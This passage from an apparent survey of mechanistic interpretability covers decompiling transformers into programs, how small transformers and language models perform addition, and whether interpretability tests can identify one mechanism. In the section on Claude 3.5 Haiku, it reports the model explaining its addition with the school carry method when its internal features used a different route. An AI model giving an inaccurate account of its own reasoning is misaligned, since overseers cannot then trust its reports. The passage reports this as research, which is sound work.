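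The program grows quickly with the size of the network. For a network with four layers and four heads per layer, it has 16,201,616 lines. The number of variables grows tenfold at each layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after the fourth layer. Each head needs a selector for every pair of variables it receives, so the 2,000 variables entering the fourth layer require 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selectors. Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by removing whole groups of lines before they expand the rest.

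GPT-2's *layer normalisation* rescales the residual stream at each position according to how much its values vary. The rewriting is exact provided that a fixed scale can replace this varying one without changing the network's behaviour.

The second step shortens the program. Huang and colleagues train a gate for every connection, and a closed gate replaces the connection's value with a constant, as in Li and Janson's ablation method. The training balances agreement with the original network against the number of open gates. They then try to replace each remaining operation with a simple one from a library, such as "attend to the same symbol", "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". When nothing in the library fits, they infer what the operation does from its inputs and outputs.

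Decompilation counts as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. An answer that differs by even one symbol counts as a mismatch.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. Handling inputs longer than any in training is called *length generalisation*. If transformers generalise this way because they contain the program, it should be possible to extract it from them.

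They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs.

| | Networks that generalised to longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
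| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The programs for two transformers that find the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines. The full program was 56 lines long for the one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for the four-layer one. The three lines average the symbols over the whole input, use each symbol's share as its logit and pick the symbol with the highest logit. This is essentially the RASP program from the beginning of this section.

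Some of the failures are weak evidence about length generalisation, because the network for addition was right on only 50% of inputs even at the training lengths, and the one for parity on 93.9%. Five algorithmic tasks allow a fairer comparison, because Huang and colleagues had both networks that generalised to longer inputs and networks that did not. Some of those that did not generalise had perfect accuracy on short inputs. In all five tasks, only the networks that generalised could be decompiled.

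The match between generalising and being decompilable is less exact across random starting points. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, varying only the starting point. At least three networks generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three others could be decompiled but did not generalise. The programs were fairly stable. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol gave the same program, while nine networks that copied strings backwards gave four different ones.

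One of the decompilation failures fits the theory well. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a dialect based on counting that theorists have linked to length generalisation. C-RASP can't express one of the formal languages, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. Decompilation failed for the network for this language, although the network did well on longer strings in their test. In harder tests in earlier work, transformers struggled to generalise perfectly on an equivalent task.

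### Brackets nested up to four deep

The formal languages include balanced brackets of one type with a limit on the depth of nesting. At every position, the network has to list all symbols that may come next. For a maximum depth of four, the specification has three cases:

- an opening bracket may follow if fewer than four brackets are open,
- a closing bracket may follow if at least one bracket is open, and
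- the string may end if no bracket is open.

The extracted program has four lines. The first averages all symbols so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start-of-string marker. The second applies an elementwise operation to these shares, the third uses the results as logits, and the fourth allows every symbol with a positive logit.

Shares alone don't reveal how many brackets are open, since one open bracket changes the shares a lot in a short string and very little in a long one. The start marker solves this problem. It occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the number of symbols, and

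number of open brackets = (share of opening − share of closing) / share of marker

| String so far | Share of marker | Share of opening | Share of closing | Open brackets | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | opening bracket or end |
| `(()` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | opening or closing bracket |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | closing bracket |

The elementwise operation applies the specification's three thresholds, one for each case of the rule. It allows an opening bracket when the difference between the two shares is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket when the difference is positive, and the end when it is zero. All three tests use the same average, much as a programmer would keep one counter and test it three times.

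No function in the library matched this operation. Huang and colleagues read the thresholds off sample inputs, so the second line of the program is still the network's own MLP. The final program gives the same output as the network on 99% of inputs.

The program also leaves out part of the definition of a balanced string. It uses only the current totals and never checks whether closing brackets were ahead at some earlier point, so it would allow the string to end after `)(`. The bracket classifier from an earlier section needs that check because it has to reject faulty strings. This network was trained only on valid strings, in which closing brackets are never ahead.

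The programs for other depths are messier. In the depth-two network, the attention head gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the average is no longer a plain count. Four other terms, based partly on the current symbol, also affect the answer. Wen and colleagues showed that unequal contributions from matched brackets must eventually cause errors, but this network made none on strings of up to 150 symbols.

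The program for depth twelve has 14 lines and two elementwise operations. The first operation roughly checks whether the brackets balance, but it wrongly discourages a second opening bracket after the first. The second operation compensates for this error. For depth three, the network generalised, but a fixed scale could not replace its layer normalisation, so there is no program. The four specifications differ in only one number, yet only the network for depth four has a mechanism as simple as the rule.

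### Cases and conjuncts in other programs

Another formal language allows a's and b's until a d appears, and b's and c's afterwards. In the extracted program, the attention head attends to the d if there is one and otherwise to the start marker. A table then lists the symbols that may follow in each case. The program gives the same output as its network on every test input and has the same two cases as the specification.

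Huang and colleagues also trained networks to count. Given 12 and 16, the network should write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and stop. One extracted program has a separate contribution for each of three cases. A table promotes the number after the current one, one attention head fetches the first number to begin the count, and another head promotes stopping if the input contains no larger number. The program adds up these contributions without choosing a branch, and the strongest one determines the output.

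A copying task shows how a network's treatment of two conjuncts can change during training. No pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice in a string, so the network can find the next symbol by looking for the position in the original string where the preceding symbol matches the last symbol written *and* the one before that matches the second-to-last symbol written.

After 3,300 training steps, the extracted program had one selector for each condition. The attention head added the two scores, so the position that met both conditions scored highest. Lindner and colleagues had worked out the same way of computing "and" by hand. In the program extracted later in training, the MLP first merged three neighbouring symbols into one variable, and a single selector then compared these combinations. The network no longer had a separate selector for each condition, but its accuracy on the longest strings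 barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.7%. This is only one network, but it shows that a decomposition that matches the specification at one point in training may not last.

### Is the definition of success circular?

One objection is that Huang and colleagues define success in terms of the language their own method uses. They count a network as decompiled only if it agrees with a short D-RASP program, and the theory already links such programs to length generalisation. If a network used a readable method that takes many lines to write in D-RASP, they would count it as a failure.

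The test also depends heavily on layer normalisation, since decompilation succeeded for almost exactly the networks where a fixed scale could replace layer normalisation. The program also has to agree with the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols. If a network makes erratic mistakes on long inputs, the program must reproduce them, which makes it longer even if the method for short inputs is simple.

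Huang and colleagues reply that they never expected the method to work for every network. They think networks that fail on longer inputs probably rely on rules of thumb that can't be written as a short program, so a failed decompilation is a finding about the network. They accept that the method can also miss a short program that exists, but think this is uncommon.

The researchers tested part of the objection directly. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols and poor on the longest ones. When they required agreement only on the short inputs, three of the six could be decompiled, so the choice of test lengths explains half of these failures. For the other three, agreement was still close to zero once a fixed scale replaced layer normalisation. In a separate test that kept the original layer normalisation and only removed connections, most of the networks that had failed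 still needed a large share of their connections.

The successes are much stronger evidence than the failures. Every line of a pruned program comes from the network's weights, and the failures show that the method doesn't produce a short program for every network. But a failed decompilation means only that this search found no compact decomposition, and the failures include five networks that generalised on formal languages.

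The successful programs also vary in quality. The library of simple operations covered only 34% of the selectors, 30% of the tables that produce logits and 19% of the MLP operations. For two networks, replacing operations with simple ones reduced agreement to 80% and 86%, below the researchers' threshold. Programs from other networks for the same two tasks had 97% and 92% agreement.

### Python programs from recurrent networks

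In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extract programs from recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. It then examines the network's hidden values, which often fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. MIPS treats the clusters as combinations of bits and the grid points as whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table. It then searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them in Python.

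For binary addition, the hidden values formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One is the output digit and the other is the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program computes

- new digit = carry xor c xor d
- new carry = 1 if carry + c + d is more than 1, and 0 otherwise

This is how people add on paper, so the network divides the task the way that specification does. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the extracted code correctly adds binary numbers of any length. However, the search favours short programs. Four clusters can stand for two bits in 24 ways, and MIPS uses the one that gives the shortest program.

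Another example shows how much a program's readability depends on how the hidden values are described. One network had to add up the last five numbers it had read. Translating it directly gave a program with five variables, starting values such as 198 and 483, and update rules such as a = −b + c + 190. MIPS can first apply transformations that change the hidden values but not the outputs, like those that Braun and colleagues analysed. With these transformations, the resulting program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs describe the same trained network, so a failure to find a readable program may only mean that nobody has tried the right transformation.

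MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and a solution had to be right on every test input. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so all 30 failures were in extracting the program. Some networks were too noisy for MIPS to identify the whole numbers. Others, such as those that report the most frequent number so far, stored continuous quantities that don't fit into a finite table. MIPS also found no program for balanced brackets or for addition in any base from three to seven, although it recovered the carry in binary addition.

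## Ordinary addition in small transformers and in large language models

The recurrent network that learned binary addition keeps a carry, as people do on paper. The usual specification of decimal addition is the method that children learn at school. Starting on the right, one adds the digits in each column and carries 1 to the next column when the total reaches ten. Every column belongs to one of three cases:

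- If its two digits add up to 8 or less, it never sends a carry to the next column.
- If they add up to 10 or more, it always sends one.
- If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on whatever carry it receives.

The sum 457 + 346 has one column of each kind.

| Column | Digits | Sum | Carry received | Digit written | Carry sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 | 13 | none | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
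| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | none |

To compute 457 + 346 = 803, a transformer that writes from left to right has to produce the 8 first, and that digit depends on the units, two columns away. If the second number were 342, adding the units would produce no carry, and the answer, 799, would begin with 7.

### Small transformers trained only on addition

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. Each digit was a separate token. In their account, the network computes each answer digit separately. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the heads supply three pieces of information:

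- the last digit of the column's own sum,
- whether the next column to the right carries, adds up to nine or does neither, and
- whether the column after that carries.

For the hundreds digit of 457 + 346, the three values are "7" (from 4 + 3), "nine" (from 5 + 4) and "carry" (from 7 + 6), which together give 8. There are only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised the answer to each, but they did not test this.

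They ablated the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On questions without carries, ablating the head that adds the column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence that the first head adds the column, but questions without carries can't show much about the other two.

Better evidence for the whole account comes from a mistake it predicts. The three heads cover only three columns, so a carry that passes through two columns summing to nine starts in a column they don't cover. A network that worked exactly this way would answer 4457 + 3546 with 7003 instead of 8003. Quirke and Barez predicted high loss on such questions and then found it.

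In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), which they have since revised, the team trained 46 transformers on addition, subtraction or both, mostly with two or three layers and with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. In the method they found, the network gives each column one of three values: carry, no carry, or uncertain if the digits add up to nine. It then combines the values of neighbouring columns by a simple rule, where X belongs to the column on the left:

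combine(X, Y) = Y if X is uncertain, and X otherwise

In 457 + 346, the tens digits sum to nine, so whether they carry is uncertain until the units are added. The units carry, so the tens carry into the hundreds. The rule can be repeated across any number of consecutive columns that sum to nine. Chip designers use much the same classification to speed up addition.

Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Of these, 27 could add, and in each one an automated search found a part of the network for every required step. The researchers studied four networks more closely. When they changed only the carry that an answer digit depended on, the affected digits changed and no others did.

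One network for five-digit addition has 152 parts, where a part is an attention head or an MLP at one position. When 48 selected parts were left unchanged and the rest were set to their average values, the network kept 94% of its accuracy. It kept 62% when the rest were set to values from other inputs instead. When the 48 parts were chosen at random, it kept none of its accuracy.

These networks therefore divide addition into the same cases as the school method, although they don't follow its order from right to left. The heads that do each job vary from network to network, and often several heads deliver the same carry, so no single one is necessary. Some networks also compute a yes-or-no carry that the school method doesn't need.

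However, the researchers helped the networks find the cases by adjusting 60% of the training examples to include more of the difficult ones, such as runs of nines. In random ten-digit sums, the longest chains of carries occur only about three times in 10,000. The extra examples did not lower the final loss of the smaller networks, which also needed a second layer. The search is also biased, because it is limited to the parts that the proposed method requires.

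### Many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them add, subtract, multiply and divide: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it receives 457 as one symbol rather than three separate digits.

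The researchers first replaced parts of the model's activity with values from other prompts to find the circuit for arithmetic. When they set everything outside the circuit to its average, the circuit kept 96% of a score based on the correct answer's logit. The MLPs in the second half of Llama3-8B produce the answer, and about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce it.

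Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another type of neuron is active when the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the logit of the correct answer, 158, a little, and none determines the answer alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

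Setting all the neurons of one type to zero lowered accuracy on questions that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other questions. The types therefore play some causal role in the model's answers, but they overlap and no single type is essential.

The account explains mistakes less well. Questions that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and these neurons supported the correct answer only slightly less. The 96% figure also describes the whole circuit, which could contain a method that a list of neuron types doesn't capture.

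Pythia's saved training checkpoints showed no evidence that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. The rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the first checkpoint where it did well, and they developed gradually from there rather than suddenly, as in grokking.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in almost the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and described the hidden values for a number a with nine quantities:

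a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first is a straight line and the others form four circles. A line and one circle together trace a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 puts all numbers with the same last digit at the same point, and the one with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden value for that number with the helix's value for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from the actual hidden value. A polynomial with as many terms raised the logit by only 3.09.

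Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock method from modular arithmetic. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test this, they replace the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas made of these waves and set the other neurons to their averages. This gives about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs.

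In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which the model combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models they tested. They acknowledge that a model may use the Clock algorithm alongside other methods.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

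*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers used a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute that has 30 million features, few of them active at once. They trace how features contribute to one answer, then test their findings by changing the features' activity in the original model.

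They found two parallel paths:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5", through what amounts to a memorised addition table for single digits.

If we take the labels literally, the answer is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, which is 95. This method needs no carry, because an estimate off by less than 5 determines the tens digit. The last-digit path matches the units column of the school method, and the estimate replaces the rest.

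An experiment on academic citations supports the last-digit path. Haiku predicts the year in a citation by adding the volume number to a year just before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for the share of Haiku's additions that the two paths explain. They report that their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

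When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the school method, but the features that produced the answer were the same two sets as before. Haiku had also answered before explaining, so the written steps could not have helped produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its method of adding separately. A model's description of its method can therefore match the specification because the training text contained it or something like it.

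### Searching for the carry

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used interchange interventions to test directly whether language models have a carry variable. For example, the base sum might be 17 + 25 = 42, which needs a carry, and the donor sum 30 + 47 = 77, which doesn't. If part of the model's hidden values represents the carry, copying that part from the donor run into the base run should change the answer from 42 to 32.

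The best method at the best layer gave the expected answer in 65% of trials for Llama-3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma-2 2B. These scores overstate the method's success, because an intervention that did nothing would be right about 25% of the time. The carry always differed in half of the test pairs, but the other half were random, and the carry differed in only about half of those.

Copying the *entire* hidden vector can't isolate a carry, but it scored up to 45% for Llama and 35% for Gemma. It can succeed when the donor's own answer equals the base answer without its carry. For example, the base problem 17 + 75 would give 82 without its carry, and the donor problem 11 + 71 also gives 82.

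Mueller and colleagues conclude that the Gemma results are at chance and the Llama results show only faint signs of success. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that their mostly linear methods can't find. They also searched only two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number.

A contest later that year produced no improvement in locating the carry. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an entry that used a non-linear function in the search. For Llama-3.1, it raised the best score for locating a city's country from 64% to 79%, but the score for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain, a problem discussed in the next section.

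The negative result fits the two-path account, in which nothing needs to represent the carry. But it is weak evidence for that account, because many other methods would also lack a carry variable, and none of these studies ran the same search on Haiku.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, describe behaviour closer to the school method. They argue that language models predict carries by looking only one column ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more. In 457 + 346, the tens digits add up to nine, so the rule doesn't determine whether the answer starts with 7 or 8.

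Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict from the next column alone. With two random numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain one time in ten. With three, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and the next column leaves it uncertain one time in five. Using only the next column resembles the one-layer transformer's method but looks even less far ahead.

### Do the accounts conflict?

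The narrow rules and the helix are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that is active for even numbers can use the circle with T = 2, and one that is active for a range of results can use the line or the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the questions that activate them most, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs.

Removing neurons of one type doesn't show which account is right either. A circle needs different neurons for its different parts, so losing some of them would harm particular sums under both accounts.

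The accounts differ on whether the model computes an intermediate result. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent rules, many of which directly raise the logits of possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a model that first forms a helix for a + b, which later layers read. Their interventions support such an intermediate result in GPT-J. But they could not isolate the step that builds the helix, so a large set of narrow rules might build it. Both accounts would then be right about different stages.

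Haiku's paths would also fit a helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the line and the largest circle give the approximate size. But this is only a resemblance between different models, and showing that the two accounts describe the same mechanism would take an experiment on one model.

### One task or general text

The small transformers represent the three carry cases, and there is little sign of them in the language models. Several differences in training could explain this:

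- The small transformers receive separate digits, whereas most of these language models receive whole numbers as single tokens.
- Sums of up to 15 digits leave no room for rules about whole numbers, whereas the language models' test questions mostly had two or three digits.
- The small transformers trained until they almost never made a mistake, on data chosen to include difficult carries. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.
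- A language model needs numbers for much else. Haiku's feature for "6 + 9" is also active in astronomical tables and in tables of costs, where the model has to recognise that addition is needed at all.

No study here changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Gemma-2 receives each digit as a separate token and still showed no carry variable, so separate digits are probably not enough to produce the school method. However, Gemma-2 got only 74% of the benchmark's additions right and may not have learned any reliable method.

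Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to large language models. In the other studies, the language models named here by version all date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings may not hold for 2026 models.

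## Whether the tests can single out one mechanism

The narrow rules and the helix both describe how language models add, and both passed tests. Each of the other findings so far also shows that some description fits a network, but a different one might fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data allow only one value for it. Similarly, a mechanism is identifiable if only one description of it passes the tests.

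Researchers develop a description in one of two ways. They can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts do, as Gao and colleagues did for closing quotation marks. The usual test is whether the circuit alone gives the same answers as the full network. Or they can propose an algorithm and search the network for its variables, as Mueller and colleagues did with the carry. The usual test is *interchange accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

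### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues apply both tests to networks so small that a computer can check a very large number of candidates. The network with 85 perfect circuits, mentioned in the first section, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes "A xor B", which one can specify in at least two ways:

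- as conjuncts: at least one of A and B is true, and they are not both true;
- as cases: either A is true and B is false, or B is true and A is false.

The researchers treated each version as an algorithm and tried to assign its two intermediate results to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange accuracy, some for the conjuncts and some for the cases. Someone who tested only one version would therefore conclude that the network follows it. The test is not very demanding here, because two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and donor.

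Starting from circuits left even more choice, with an average of 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates for each of the 85 circuits. One reason is that there may be several places to draw the line between a neuron's "true" and "false" values. For example, a neuron that outputs A + B has the values 0, 1 and 2, so it can be read as an "or" if the line is at ½ and as an "and" if it is at 1½. In one trained circuit, the same neuron could be read as "not both" or as "neither", depending on the line.

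These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for xor on another network of the same size. Only four passed, and the case version was not among them. All four rely on whether both inputs are true and whether at least one is. Two are De Morgan versions of each other, and the other two repeat the check for at least one true input. The interchange test therefore favoured the conjuncts in that network, but it could not identify which neuron carried "at least one", because two different neurons passed.

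The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening both hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

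### Evidence from larger models

It is impossible to count every circuit in a large network, but researchers can still look for examples. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It treats them as interchangeable versions of one mechanism, so finding many circuits does not necessarily mean that the network has many algorithms.

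Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons in three small language models. The questions took two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Copying the 12 neurons' values from a question about the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "France", in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

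In other cases, only one set of parts works. He and colleagues tested five models of GPT-2's design, differing only in their random starting points, on completing a sentence with one of two names. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads carried the answer often enough to pass their threshold. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. Whether a circuit is unique therefore depends on the kind of part, the number of parts allowed and how often the intervention has to succeed.

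### What an unrestricted map can do

The theory behind interchange interventions is *causal abstraction*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables so that interventions have the same effect in both. The definition does not limit how complicated the map can be.

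Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the definition has almost no content. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, for interventions that use values from real inputs. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- one can list the possible inputs, as with text;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
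- for each possible answer, some setting of each layer's values produces it;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to give each variable a place in the right order.

For example, the one-neuron network for "A and B" has h = ReLU(A + B − 1) and the logit h − ½. If we add a hidden neuron g = ReLU(2A + B) that the output doesn't use, the hidden layer now distinguishes all four inputs, as the theorem requires.

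| A | B | h | g | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The answer depends only on h, so nothing after the hidden layer uses A or B separately. An unrestricted map can nevertheless make it look as though the network has a variable for each. The map labels every pair of hidden values with the A and B that produced it. An interchange intervention then goes like this:

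1. The base input is A = 0, B = 1, with hidden values (0, 1). The donor is A = 1, B = 0, with hidden values (0, 2).
2. The map translates both pairs into their labels, and the experimenter replaces the base's A with the donor's. The new label is A = 1, B = 1.
3. The map translates this label back into the hidden values (1, 3).
4. The logit is ½, so the network answers "yes", as an algorithm with separate variables predicts.

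Every other pair of inputs also gives the predicted answer, so interchange accuracy is perfect. But translating "A = 1, B = 1" back into h = 1 requires the map itself to compute "A and B", the step the experimenter was looking for in the network.

The general proof uses the same trick. In a deeper network, an intervention can produce a combination of labels that no real input has. The map then sends that combination to an unused hidden state that happens to lead to the right answer. Hidden values are real numbers, so there are always enough unused states.

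### Limiting the map

If the map is restricted to single neurons, the example correctly fails the test. In the trial above, h is 0 in both runs and the output does not depend on g, so copying either neuron leaves the answer at "no".

Linear maps fail too, because none can pass both the trial above and a second trial with the same donor but the base A = 0, B = 0. With a linear map, an intervention changes the hidden values in proportion to the difference between donor and base. In the first trial, the two runs differ only in g, by 1, and the intervention has to raise h from 0 to more than ½. In the second, they differ only in g, by 2, so the same intervention raises h to more than 1 and the network answers "yes". The correct answer is "no", because only A is now true.

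The two-neuron network from the first section, which has a failure detector for each condition, passes every trial when the experimenter copies one neuron. A test can therefore distinguish the two networks when it is restricted to linear maps, but not when it is unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether this happens in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. The variables for the two comparisons were hard to find in the last hidden layer of a trained network with linear maps, but seemed to be present in every layer with nonlinear maps. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights. On a name-completion task, they reached nearly 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

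Another experiment separated the trained model from the random one by testing the maps on sentences with names that were not in their training data. The nonlinear map stopped working on a random 410-million-parameter Pythia model, apparently because it had relied on the particular names. On the trained version, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new inputs of the same kind is a weaker safeguard, since the 80% in the comparison task also came from inputs that the map had not seen.

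The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training may fail to find it. One algorithm in the comparison task stores a copy of the first item, and even nonlinear maps for that algorithm stayed at about 50% on new inputs.

A restricted map can miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. This may be why the search for the carry in language models failed. But finding the carry with a very flexible map would have proved little unless the same map failed on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

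### Comparing two models without naming their mechanism

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two models work in the same way, which they call *interpretive equivalence*, without first describing how either works. They make variants of each model by changing only parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's hidden values into another's.

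Each round makes two comparisons, one for each model, and asks whether the model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. If s is the number of times it is, over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If two models share a mechanism, each model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, or once per round, and the score should be near 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

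Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs in RASP, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average against each other, and sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. So the score also reflects looser similarities between methods.

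The results for pretrained models were less clear-cut but agreed with earlier circuit studies. On a name-completion task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. However, two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected.

In principle, one could compile a specification into a transformer and compare a trained network with it in this way. But the method requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and more than one circuit can often explain the same behavior. A low score might also mean only that the two models encode the same variables differently.

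The definition itself depends on the level of detail and the maps allowed. All networks that compute the same function are equivalent if a description contains only inputs and outputs, but a network is equivalent only to an exact copy if the description contains every weight. The disagreement over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one method is partly about which level between these extremes is right.

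### Ways to narrow the choice

Preferring the simplest explanation may not single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. The two versions of xor are about equally simple, since each combines two intermediate results with one gate. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the mechanism, since a short D-RASP program may be very long when written as a logical formula. Even if one explanation is the simplest, training may not have produced that mechanism.

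Researchers can also require every step to match, as Palumbo and colleagues' axioms do, and require evidence that the parts left out have no effect. These requirements exclude algorithms that agree with the network only in their final answers. They do not help when the map is unrestricted, because the map in the theorem already matches every variable of the algorithm.

Predictions about new inputs are more useful, especially predictions of mistakes. Quirke and Barez predicted missed carries, and Gao and colleagues predicted wrongly closed lists. Neither mistake follows from the specification, so a rival explanation that only restates the correct rule would not have predicted either.

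Some researchers may accept several explanations if each predicts what interventions will do. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different quantities but make the same predictions. However, explanations that make the same predictions for the interventions tried so far may make different ones for others, so ablations may separate two explanations that pass the same interchange interventions. If a network computes xor through conjuncts, disabling the "not both" test should cause an error only when both inputs are true. If it uses cases, disabling the test for "A without B" should cause an error only when A is true and B is false.

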